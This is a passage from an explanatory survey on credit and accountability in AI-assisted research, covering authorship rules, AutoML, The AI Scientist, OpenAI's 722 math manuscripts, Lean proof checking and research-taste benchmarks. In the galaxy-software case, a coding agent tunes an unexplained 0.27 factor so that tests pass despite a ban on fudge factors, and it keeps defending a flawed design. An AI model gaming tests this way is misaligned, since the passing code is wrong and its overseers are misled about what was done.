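# Credit and responsibility in AI-assisted research and automated machine learning

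## What do credit and responsibility mean in research?

In AI-assisted research, an AI system does part of the work, such as writing code, running experiments, proving theorems or drafting the paper. In automated machine learning, an older neighbouring field, software searches for a better machine-learning model. In both, people often still choose the problem, decide what counts as success and choose what to publish. Because people and software share the work, it is harder to say who deserves recognition for a result and who must answer for it if it is wrong. Journals, universities and courts worked out rules on both points for teams of people, and this section starts with the terms they use.

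### Credit, authorship, accountability and liability

Credit is recognition that a person or system contributed to a result, such as a name on a paper or a line in the acknowledgments. Accountability is the duty to explain a result, answer questions about it and correct it. Researchers owe that duty to specific groups, and *Creating a responsible authorship culture in science* (Kiermer, Adams and colleagues, 2026) mentions other scientists, funders and the populations that researchers study.

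Authorship carries both credit and responsibility. Many journals refer to *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, the authorship rules of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). These rules require an author to have contributed substantially to the design, the data or the analysis, to have drafted the paper or reviewed it critically, to approve the final version, and to agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work. Someone who only raised the money or only edited the prose gets an acknowledgment.

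Making every author accountable for "all aspects" of a paper asks a lot of a statistician whose co-author ran the microscope. In *Transparency in authors' contributions and responsibilities to promote integrity in scientific publication*, McNutt, Bradford and colleagues (2018) proposed a looser rule. Authors answer personally for their own part and commit to making sure that someone investigates and resolves questions about the rest. The proposal also counts creating new software as a contribution that qualifies for authorship, and drops the requirement that every author help with the writing. Kiermer and colleagues favor a similar rule, but insist that at least one named person be responsible for the whole paper. The looser rule suits large teams better and still makes someone answerable for every part of a paper.

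In practice, credit and accountability do not always go together. A guest author is named on the paper without having made a substantive contribution, and so cannot answer for the work. A ghost author contributed but is not listed, generally to hide a conflict of interest, so readers do not know whom to ask. Kiermer and colleagues examined the authorship guidelines of 145 large US research universities and found that only 61 explicitly connected credit with accountability.

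Legal liability, by contrast, is an obligation that a court can enforce, such as paying damages. Organisations often bear it. In December 2025 the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston agreed to pay $15 million to settle allegations that it had made false statements in connection with federal research grants. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Dana-Farber Cancer Institute Agrees to Pay $15M to Settle Fraud Allegations*, the institute admitted that its researchers had used six grants for work behind 14 papers with misrepresented or duplicated images and data. Some of the papers used the same image to represent different mice. The institute also admitted that a supervising researcher had not overseen this work sufficiently. In Retraction Watch's *Dana-Farber settles suit alleging image manipulation for $15 million* (2025), a lawyer for the whistleblower said that the settlement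 faults the supervisor for a repeated pattern of flawed data rather than for fraud.

The people named on the papers had the credit, the supervisor took blame for oversight, and the institute paid. The parties settled, so no court found anyone liable. Sholto David, the outsider who had spotted the image problems and brought the suit, was due $2.6 million of the settlement. With so many contributors, it is hard to say whose fault an outcome is. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of "many hands" in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) recounts that she also warned against shifting blame to computers as if they were moral actors.

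### The CRediT roles

An author list shows that someone contributed to a paper, but not what they did. NISO's *Origins of CRediT*, a history from the US information standards body, gives several reasons why the list alone stopped being enough. Lists in some fields, especially physics, have become very long, and guest and ghost authors distort them. The order of names also has no common meaning, since economists often list authors alphabetically while biologists use the order to signal who did most. A 2012 workshop hosted by the Wellcome Trust and Harvard University led to the Contributor Role Taxonomy, or CRediT, a standard list of 14 roles that journals have used widely since 2015.

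The NISO roles that cover the thinking are conceptualization (ideas and overall goals) and methodology (designing the method or creating models). Investigation means performing the experiments or collecting the data, software means writing and testing code, and data curation means cleaning, annotating and maintaining data. Formal analysis is the statistics or computation, validation is checking that results can be reproduced, and visualization is presenting the data. Writing has two roles, one for the original draft and one for review and editing. The other four roles are supervision, project administration, funding acquisition and resources, which include materials, instruments and computing power.

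Under CRediT, one person can hold several roles and several people can share one, with an optional note of who led. NISO is emphatic that CRediT describes contributions and does not settle who is an author. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) point out in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* that the roles may not capture who authorised a decision. For example, CRediT has no specific role for choosing which result to publish. This gap matters a good deal once software does the labour.

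### Seven steps from question to paper

A research pipeline is the series of steps from choosing a problem to publishing a result. This account divides it into seven.

1. Choose: somebody picks the question, and in doing so passes over others.
2. Specify: somebody fixes the terms of the experiment, meaning its question, data, metric, budget and rules. Together these are the experiment specification.
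3. Design: somebody, or something, decides what exactly to try, such as a drug dose or a network architecture.
4. Run: the work gets done, with many small decisions along the way about crashes, retries and odd readings.
5. Evaluate: each attempt receives a score on the chosen metric.
6. Select: most attempts drop out and one or a few become "the result".
7. Report: somebody decides what to claim, which failures to mention and whether to publish at all.

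Real projects loop back, of course. A bad score at step five often sends people back to step three, and sometimes to step one.

Performing a research step is different from having authority over it. In Co-Scientist, a system for generating biomedical hypotheses, AI agents produce and rank the hypotheses, and a human scientist selects which ones go on to the laboratory. Zheng and colleagues add that human approval is substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence, ask for more checks and overrule the recommendation in practice. Otherwise, the person who signed off may be blamed for something they could not control.

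Autonomy here means how far a system completes a given step without human decisions. It can be high at one step and absent at the next, so a single grade for a whole project, such as a score from 0 to 5, can hide the variation. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) argues that a model may predict protein structures very well yet have little or no scientific autonomy, because people generally supply its problem, data and measure of success.

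### Agents, and the searches that came before them

An agent is an AI model that acts in steps, using tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. It consists of a base model, which is the trained model before anybody adds tools or instructions, and a harness, which is the prompts, tools and control code that make the base model an agent. When an agent or any other program searches for a good design, the search space is the set of designs it is allowed to try, and the evaluator is the program, model or person that scores each one. A held-out test plays no part in developing or selecting the system it scores. Researchers usually compare candidates during the search on separate data, the validation set, which cannot also serve as the held-out test because it helps select the winner.

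Automated machine learning began as a search within limits that people set. In *Auto-WEKA*, Thornton, Hutter and colleagues (2012) took the 39 classification algorithms in an existing software package and used an optimiser to search for the algorithm and settings with the lowest average error until a time budget ran out. Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to the design of neural networks. A controller network proposed an architecture, a computer trained it, and its accuracy on validation data became the controller's reward. For each layer of an image-recognition network, the controller chose the height and width of the filters from the values 1, 3, 5 and 7, and their number from 24, 36, 48 and 64. That gives 64 options per layer and about 69 billion possible six-layer networks, before counting the connections between layers,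 but people already knew how to build every type of network in the space. After 12,800 architectures, Zoph and Le took the best one, tuned four training settings with a small search, and only then computed the test score, once. A survey, *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), noted that human knowledge makes the space smaller and easier to search, but may also keep the search from finding anything people had not thought of. *AutoML-Zero* (2020) loosened the limits by starting from basic mathematical operations, and its evolutionary search rediscovered simple two-layer neural networks.

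Language models widened the search space much further. In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, a language model writes each candidate program in one or a few calls, an automatic evaluator scores the candidates, and an evolutionary loop builds on the best. Newer systems, as *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes them, give more of the experimental process to coding agents that inspect code, run tests and revise their approach over many steps. The simplest version is autoresearch, AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's code repository, in which one agent repeatedly edits a training script. *Remember, Don't Re-read* (2026) notes that the agent can modify arbitrary code, so its search space is not a fixed set of options as in older methods. Whether agents use that freedom has to be tested. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) observes that an agent that only adjusts numbers within a fixed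 architecture offers little beyond the classical tools.

### An invented example: sixty training recipes

Suppose two university researchers, Ana and Ben, want a program that recognises crop diseases from photographs of leaves. Ana picks the problem and a public collection of 40,000 photographs. They agree on a metric, the share of photographs the program labels correctly, and a budget of 60 one-hour training runs. Ben sets aside 5,000 photographs for validation and another 5,000 for a held-out test. He writes a basic training script and a scoring script, and gives a commercial AI agent permission to change only the training script.

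Over a weekend, the agent writes and runs 60 training recipes, each made up of the code and settings that determine how a model learns. The best scores 91.8% on the validation photographs. The runner-up scores 91.6% and trains in a third of the time, so Ana picks it. She runs the held-out test once, gets 90.9%, and publishes that figure with Ben.

| Step | What happened | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
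| Choose | Leaf diseases, from photographs | Ana |
| Specify | Data, metric, 60 runs, no changes to the scoring | Ana and Ben |
| Design | 60 recipes | The agent, starting from Ben's script and within his rules |
| Run | Training, including repairs after two crashes | The agent |
| Evaluate | A score for each recipe | Ben, through the script he wrote |
| Select | The cheaper runner-up | Ana |
| Report | The 90.9% figure, the text, the decision to publish | Ana and Ben |

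We should expect a drop like the one from 91.6% to 90.9% when picking among many attempts. If all 60 recipes were equally good and luck moved each score independently by about 0.3 points (one standard deviation), the best score would still be about 0.7 points too high on average. Ben made the published number believable by reserving a held-out test, which he decided to do before the agent started work.

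"The AI did it" is true of two rows in the table. It leaves out the problem, the metric, the protected scoring script and the choice of the runner-up. A reader who believed it might expect the same agent to do as well on a new crop without anyone setting up the work. It also leaves out the company that trained the base model and the people who photographed the leaves.

"The team did it" is correct about accountability. Ana and Ben must answer for the paper, and journals with a policy on the matter do not accept an AI system as an author. But the sentence also suggests that they devised the recipe. Suppose the chosen recipe trains the model on blurred photographs first and sharp ones later, an idea that neither of them had. A reader who wants to know why this helps is right to ask them, but they may have to run new experiments before they can answer.

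How much the agent contributes also depends on how much Ben lets it change. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) ran a real comparison of this sort on autoresearch in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* The task was to train a small language model in five-minute trials and lower its bits per byte, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Each method had 24 hours of training time and three repeats, and the starting recipe scored about 0.991. An agent built on the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B, allowed only to pick values for 14 settings, reached 0.9904, hardly an improvement. When allowed to rewrite the training code, an agent with the same base model reached 0.9814. A classical optimiser with no language model did better than either, reaching 0.9768 using only the 14 settings. With Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest models available at the time, the code-editing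 agent reached 0.9770, a tie with the classical optimiser given the spread between repeats.

"The agent" therefore achieved an improvement of about 1% under one set of permissions and almost none under the other. Even the narrow search depended on several contributions. Karpathy wrote the starting script, a parser automatically extracted the 14 settings from it, and Ferreira and colleagues set the permitted range for each by hand.

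## Which decisions do people make when AI writes the paper or the proof?

Ana and Ben's agent wrote training recipes and ran them. In real projects since 2025, AI systems have gone further by proposing hypotheses, writing whole papers and proving open theorems. People still made many decisions in each project, though not always at the same steps.

### A machine-written paper at a workshop

Researchers at the company Sakana AI and at universities in Britain and Canada built The AI Scientist, a system that produces complete machine-learning papers, from the idea to the list of references. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

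A person starts the system by naming a research area. The system proposes directions within that area, each with a title, a reason to pursue it and a plan for experiments. It then searches a database of published papers and drops directions that are too close to existing work.

The system then runs experiments. In the more open-ended of its two modes, it writes its own code and explores variations as a branching tree. A language model writes a plan and a program, the system runs the program, and a model that can read images reviews the plots. If the program crashes or a plot is misleading, the system marks that branch as buggy and may repair it later. The search has four stages: get a basic version working, tune its settings, run the main experiments, and vary or remove parts of the method to see which ones matter. After each stage, a language model picks the most promising branch as the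 starting point for the next. The system then fills in a blank conference template section by section and passes the manuscript to an automated reviewer built from language models.

Lu and colleagues designed this sequence, including the prompts and the rules for ending each stage. Within it, the system chose what to investigate and how.

To see how human reviewers would judge the papers, the team submitted three of them to a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. The workshop was about the limitations of deep learning and welcomed negative results. Its organisers had agreed to the experiment, and reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from an AI system but not which ones. They gave one of the three papers scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, which was above the workshop's average acceptance threshold.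 The other two fell short. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted the higher-scoring paper, but the team withdrew it. They had decided in advance to withdraw every AI-generated submission so as not to set a precedent before researchers had agreed on standards for such work.

Sakana AI describes the submissions as "unedited, fully AI-generated papers". That is accurate about the text, since nobody changed the ideas, code or wording, but people chose which papers the reviewers saw. The researchers selected the most promising outputs by hand at each stage, and picked the final three because their ideas fitted the workshop, their code ran and correctly implemented the ideas, and their formatting was right.

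Lu and colleagues argue that the filtering only saved money, because without it the system would have produced the same three papers along with others. This is a fair point about who wrote the successful paper, but the one-in-three success rate applies only to manuscripts that people had already screened. If, hypothetically, only one in 20 unscreened manuscripts would pass review, a team good at spotting sound code could still submit three and get one accepted.

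The workshop's bar was also fairly low. It accepted 70% of submissions, so about two of three typical papers would have got in. The team's own reviewers judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32%. Peer review is also noisy. Lu and colleagues cite an experiment at another conference in which human reviewers had a balanced accuracy of 66%, where guessing gets about 50%. Three scores on one paper show that the system can produce an acceptable workshop paper, but they are weak evidence of how good its next one would be.

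### A physicist and a coding agent

In the AI Scientist project, people set up the process and picked from its output. Nhat-Minh Nguyen, a cosmologist at the University of Tokyo, had to step in halfway through a project with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) describes in detail how Nguyen supervised the agent over 12 working days and 57 sessions to build a program of about 2,100 lines that predicts how galaxies cluster.

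An established program already did this calculation, so Nguyen used its output as an answer key and had tests written before the code. Nguyen also set rules at the start, including a ban on "fudge factors", numbers tuned only to make a test pass.

Nguyen documented 15 issues and counted 10 that the agent resolved on its own, typically by comparing intermediate numbers with the answer key until it found the faulty step. Nguyen sped up two more by noticing that some quantities had the wrong size. The agent also explored the older program's source code without being told to, found two ways of doing the calculation, and chose to copy the simpler one.

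That choice delayed the work for 33 sessions. Sound waves in the early universe left a faint regular pattern in the spacing of galaxies, and large-scale motions of matter blur it. In astronomers' maps, the amount of blurring depends on the angle to the line of sight, but the simpler route assumes it is the same in every direction. The agent kept adjusting coefficients within that structure, and each fix improved one output while making another worse, with errors ranging from 8% to 86%. When Nguyen suggested in general terms that the structure itself might be wrong, the agent defended its design and carried on. It changed course only when Nguyen named the physical effect and proposed a redesign. It then rebuilt this part of the program in a single session, and the errors fell to between 1% and 2%.

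Two outputs still narrowly failed their tests. The agent tried multiplying one term by various numbers between 0 and 1, found that 0.27 brought every error below 1%, and saved that as the solution, which passed all the tests. Nguyen asked what 0.27 stood for in the theory, and it didn't stand for anything. The agent had tuned it to the one set of cosmological parameters used in those tests, and it would have given wrong predictions for others. Nguyen then pointed out that an earlier part of the calculation also needed the angle-dependent blurring. Changing three lines of code made every output pass without a tuned number.

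Nguyen calls three interventions decisive: the redesign, the rejection of 0.27, and the identification of the correct formula. Nguyen says the agent accounted for most of the time spent but gives no percentage. Time seems a poor measure of contribution, since 33 of the 57 sessions (58%) went into a structure that could not work.

Nguyen would rather weigh contributions by how hard they are to replace. By that measure, the physicist's three judgments count for much more than the ten routine repairs, which any capable coding agent could have made. This seems better than counting hours, but it makes credit depend on what replacements exist. If next year's agent generates the question "What does 0.27 mean?" unprompted, a physicist who asks it will get less credit under this rule for the same work.

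The evidence comes from one project, and some of it is weak. The development log records the fixes but not who proposed them, so the account of who did what relies on Nguyen's memory, checked against the agent's review of its own session logs. The count of ten also overstates the agent's contribution, because one of the ten "autonomous" events listed in Nguyen's appendix is the agent's introduction of the 0.27 factor. And because Nguyen stepped in only when the agent was stuck, there was little chance of seeing a case where the physicist's hunch was wrong and the agent was right.

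### Erdős problems that already had solutions

Nguyen's tests could pass even when the physics was wrong. In mathematics, a complete proof shows that a theorem is true, but the proof may still be someone else's work.

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős and made progress on eleven more. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*, Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues these problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers. OpenAI researchers acknowledged this and deleted or revised their posts, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing.

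The model had done something useful, because mathematicians get little benefit from a solution that the keeper of the catalogue doesn't know about. The mistake came in evaluation and reporting, which people controlled. They treated a label on a website as a test of novelty, when it showed only what one well-informed person knew. The mathematicians who had published the proofs deserved credit for them, while GPT-5 and the people who had directed its search deserved credit for finding them.

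AI systems have since solved Erdős problems that really were open. Storyboard18 reported that by January 2026 several problems in the archive had moved from open to solved within weeks, with AI systems credited with a role in many of the solutions. In some cases the AI had made progress autonomously, and in others it had found earlier research that helped. A statement that AI "helped solve" a problem can therefore still mean either.

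### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's mathematical results grew quickly during 2026, while people did less of the work on each one. In February the company published attempts at all ten problems of First Proof, a challenge set by experts. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that human supervision was limited, that at least five attempts were likely correct, and that one OpenAI had been confident about was wrong. In August the company announced ten advances on long-standing problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that finding all ten solutions cost roughly $2,000 in computing at the company's prices. Humans still prepared the manuscripts, using the same model, according to a company explanation quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

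On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an unreleased model wrote them. OpenAI said that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service.

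The model attempted about 4,000 problems, and results were published for 372 of them, or roughly 9%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI listed 63% of the 372 as fully solved and reported special cases for another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems attempted, which is still an extraordinary number of open problems to solve at once. One of the results is a proof that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are spaced, do not occur in a region where nobody had been able to rule them out. But predicting how the model would do on a new problem requires knowing how many problems it attempted, as well as how many it produced results for.

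Mathematicians had posed the problems, in some cases decades earlier. OpenAI decided which ones to attempt, how to prompt the model, how much computing to allow, and when and how to publish. Choosing 4,000 problems is very different from Ana picking leaf diseases, because the model could try them all and nobody had to judge that a particular one was promising.

"A single prompt" is also a weaker measure of human input than it seems, because one prompt can be anything from a bare statement of the problem to a page of advice about which method to try. Leech and colleagues found that only ten of the proofs came with their prompts, so outsiders have to take OpenAI's description of the rest on trust. They also point out that the zeta-function result did not come from the standard procedure, which probably means it took far more than three hours of computing.

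OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two other papers depended on. Leech and colleagues counted another 14 proofs that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level. But when a model produces many papers that build on one another, one error can invalidate several of them. For example, the manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem for rational numbers, a famous question about whether any algorithm can determine which equations have solutions in fractions, relies on two other new results in the same release.

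The model wrote the withdrawn papers, but OpenAI answered for them by posting the notice and taking them down. In August, after experts accused the company of research misconduct over its mathematical results, a spokesperson told Scientific American that OpenAI takes responsibility for the results' correctness (*OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, 2026). For the October release, OpenAI took advice from an independent group of mathematicians, which it had introduced two weeks earlier in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. According to Constantin, these mathematicians described the release as "the beginning, not the completion".

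### What a proof checker settles

None of the three withdrawn papers came with code that a computer could check. About 45% of the 722 did, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning to use Lean. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics so precisely that software can verify it. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

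A person or an AI writes a statement and its proof in Lean. Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules. If it does, the statement is true, whether a famous mathematician or a language model wrote the proof. A sign error like the one in October would have made the check fail. Lean can have bugs, and in 2026 developers dealt with one that affected its soundness, its guarantee against accepting false proofs. Still, a successful check is much stronger evidence than a careful human reading of a 200-page argument.

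The check establishes that the formal statement is true, so somebody has to make sure that it is the statement people care about. The Xena post gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. A careless version in Lean lets a, b and c be any natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. That version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement and would only reject an attempt to prove it. The more worrying mistake is to write a formal statement that is easier to prove than the intended theorem, and then give a valid proof of it.

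An expert can check a short statement in a minute or so. The formal statement of the new zeta-function result is nine lines long and uses a definition from Lean's standard library, which human experts check, so Leech and colleagues see little room for trickery. Other statements are much harder to check. A recent formal version of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that are not yet in the library. About 5,600 lines of definitions are crucial to an AI-generated proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of a certain kind of symmetry. The Xena blogger had not met anybody who claimed to have checked the most intricate of these definitions, and thinks the best evidence that they are right is that the proof goes through. This makes some sense, since a complete list with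 one wrong entry would probably be false and so impossible to prove.

In the October release, the presence of Lean code did not always mean that Lean had checked a paper's main result. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38, or one in eight, had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and the blogger's impression is that the company published before some of the formal versions were complete.

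Writing the formal statement is like the "specify" step of an experiment. Whoever writes it decides what a successful check will mean, just as Ben decided what the agent's score would mean when he wrote the scoring script. When an AI writes both the statement and the proof, a person who reads the statement carefully does some of the most important work in the project, even if it takes only a minute.

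Lean also cannot check whether a result is new. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that an internal model had produced a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof was 13 million lines long, and the Xena blogger could not compile it until Anthropic lent out a machine with 96 processor cores. It was a huge achievement in formalisation, but the mathematical argument follows a 1995 exposition of the proof by Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor, as Xena's *FLT* (2026) explains. Lean would have accepted the proof just the same if the model had invented the argument. Likewise, if GPT-5 had translated the old solutions to the Erdős problems into Lean, they would all have passed, but Weil's claim would still have been wrong.

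Checking a proof in Lean doesn't show who had the idea. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of AI, and the community that maintains Lean confirmed the proof. In an announcement quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026), the community expressed full confidence in "Alpöge's proof" and added, "we congratulate him on this achievement". Its confidence comes from the check, but deciding whom to congratulate requires other evidence, such as an account of who suggested what and when.

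Such an account has to be fairly detailed, because "guiding" agents can mean very different things. In Nguyen's project, guidance included both a vague suggestion that achieved nothing and a specific idea that rescued the work. Suppose a mathematician guides a team of agents to a proof, which Lean would accept whoever supplied the ideas. If the mathematician only picked the problem and told the agents when they were going round in circles, most of the mathematical ideas came from the agents. If the mathematician supplied the central strategy and the agents filled in the steps, the result is much closer to an ordinary proof with very capable assistants.

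### The cases side by side

| Step | The AI Scientist | Galaxy software | 722 manuscripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose | People gave the workshop's theme; the system chose the ideas | Nguyen | OpenAI, from problems that mathematicians had posed |
| Specify | People set the stages, prompts and stopping rules | Nguyen set the answer key and the rules | OpenAI set the prompts and the computing budget |
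| Design | The system, with people filtering its ideas | The agent, until Nguyen proposed the redesign | The model |
| Run | The system | The agent | The model |
| Evaluate | Language models, then human reviewers | Automatic tests, then Nguyen | Lean for some papers, people for others |
| Select | People, at each stage | Nguyen, who rejected the 0.27 solution | OpenAI |
| Report | The system wrote the papers; people submitted and withdrew them | Nguyen | The model wrote the papers; OpenAI published them and withdrew three |

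The AI did the "run" step in every project, and people or companies decided what to release. The projects differ most in the middle rows, plausibly because their automatic evaluators differ in quality. Nguyen contrasts the galaxy software with an earlier project in which AI agents built a compiler, a program that translates code for a computer to run. The compiler tests captured everything that mattered, so people could leave the agents alone. Lean checks the validity of a proof almost as completely, which is why a company can give a model 4,000 problems. The galaxy tests only compared numbers, so a physicist had to ask whether the numbers were right for the right reasons. If this explanation is correct, people will hand over decisions first in fields where software can check whether an answer is good, and the decisions they keep there will mostly be what to ask and what to publish.

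They would still have to answer for what they publish. Mirończuk (2026), in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, argues that researchers may delegate substantive judgments to a model as long as they can understand, justify and defend the resulting claims, even if they couldn't produce the work from scratch. Nguyen passes this test, and asking what 0.27 meant was a way of applying it. The 722 manuscripts are a harder case, because a Lean check can justify a theorem without anybody understanding the proof, and a mathematician who spent a week on each manuscript would need almost 14 years to read them all.

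## Can AI systems choose and design the experiments?

Nguyen's coding agent spent 33 sessions on a structure that could not succeed, although the code it wrote worked throughout. It lacked what researchers often call research taste, the judgment of what to try next and when to start again. Taste is hard to measure because an agent that writes better code will usually get better results even if its ideas are no better. Several studies in 2026 tried to test judgment more directly and reached different conclusions about how much of it AI systems have.

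### Designing experiments for a fixed coder

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) divides research taste into picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. The benchmark supplies the problem and tests the other two skills. The Researcher, a model or a human expert, describes experiments in words. A separate agent, the Coder, writes the code, runs it and reports back. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, and nobody tells it whether its instructions come from a person or a model. Because every Researcher works with the same Coder, differences in results should come mostly from the choice of experiments.

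The Researcher reads each report and designs the next experiment until it has used 40 hours of computing on one high-end graphics processor or 120 hours have passed. It sees only its validation scores, and its final result comes from a held-out test.

Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that no solutions end up in training data. The themes they disclose are choosing data to train a language model on, training one from scratch, fine-tuning an existing one, modelling human preferences, and making models resist prompts designed to misuse them. Some tasks use text and others use images.

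For comparison, they recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, with research experience in the task's field. They paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours on the relevant literature beforehand, and did not let them use AI to design or interpret experiments. The best human attempt at each task became the expert baseline.

The main measure is the compute multiplier, which compares how much computing the expert and the model need to reach the same score. Two runs rarely finish level, so the lower of the two final scores becomes the target. The weaker run counts as having used its whole budget, and the stronger run counts only the hours it took to reach the target:

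compute multiplier = expert's hours to the target ÷ model's hours to the target

If the model reaches the expert's final score after 20 hours, its multiplier is 40 ÷ 20 = 2. If the expert passes the model's final score after 10 hours, the model's multiplier is 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25. Each model attempts each task six times. Jaffe and Sherburn take the geometric mean over the attempts and then over the tasks, so that multipliers of 2 and 0.5 average to 1.

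This works badly for models far from the human level. For instance, a model that overtakes the expert gets no credit for how much further it goes. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare each model with whichever of three references (GPT-4, Claude Opus 5.0 and the experts) is closest in date, and convert the result into expert units.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3. On average, it would need about 17 hours of computing to match what the best expert achieved in 40 hours. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, and the result covers only seven tasks because the model refused the eighth. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including pay.

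The human experts were at a disadvantage because they could not use AI to help plan their experiments, although experts in 2026 normally would. But the benchmark also favors them by comparing the best human attempt with the average of a model's six attempts.

The multiplier also measures speed more than quality. Among leading models, it has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Jaffe and Sherburn also scored the final results on a scale where a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the expert gets 1. That score has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration. The speed at which models reach a given result is therefore improving much faster than the quality of their final results.

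In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts were better than Claude Fable 5.1 at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between repeated runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. In the leaf-disease example, where luck moved each score by about 0.3 points, an expert who had measured the variation would have treated 91.8% and 91.6% as a tie.

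Few of the designs were very original. A language model sorted 540 of the models' submissions by whether they tuned a known recipe, combined published components, modified a component or invented a new one. It found no inventions among them or among about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. The experts' submissions contained no inventions either, and 72% were combinations. This suggests that doing well in 40 hours of computing didn't require a new idea.

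In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested invention directly by asking agents to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. In the paper's technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of that technique's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The test covered only one technique, but it is a reason not to read the 2.3 as a measure of inventiveness.

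### Suggesting a better next step

TasteVal's problems are artificial, though Jaffe and Sherburn designed them to resemble work at AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test based on real sessions from January to March 2026, in which the company's researchers had used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic picked 129 moments when the researcher had chosen a direction that sent the session off course before it recovered.

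Various Claude models saw the work up to that point and suggested what to do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. It preferred the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. It preferred the suggestion from Mythos Preview, the best in April 2026, 64% of the time.

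Mythos Preview does not necessarily have better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. Suppose two equally good advisers each suggest a sound next step 70% of the time, independently of each other. When the first adviser is wrong, the second will still be right 70% of the time, so a comparison limited to those cases will make the second look far better. A comparison limited to the second adviser's mistakes would make the first look better.

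The judge had access to the outcome of the research, which further biased the comparison in the model's favour. The outcome showed that the researcher's step had led nowhere, but nobody had tried the model's step, so there was no similar evidence against it. A suggestion could also win because it happened to point toward the eventual answer, even if nothing known at the time supported it.

Anthropic acknowledges that this is not a like-for-like comparison with human judgment. In a footnote, it says it ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If every move were either strong or a detour, more than about two-thirds of the researchers' moves would have to be detours for Mythos Preview to beat them overall, which seems unlikely for people who finish projects.

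The test is more useful for comparing models, since all of them were compared with the same human choices. With 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of about eight or nine points, so the rise from 51% to 64% is probably real but could be much smaller or larger. TasteVal also suggests that 51% is far from parity with experts. On four of its tasks, Opus 4.5 had a compute multiplier of 0.14, meaning the best experts could match it with about a seventh of the computing.

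### Two open research questions

A research project requires many decisions beyond choosing a single next step. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents whole projects with no score to improve. They took the central question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the findings.

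One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how well people can control them. The other was how to build a detector for a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The detector should warn when new data no longer resembles the model's training data, a problem known as distribution shift.

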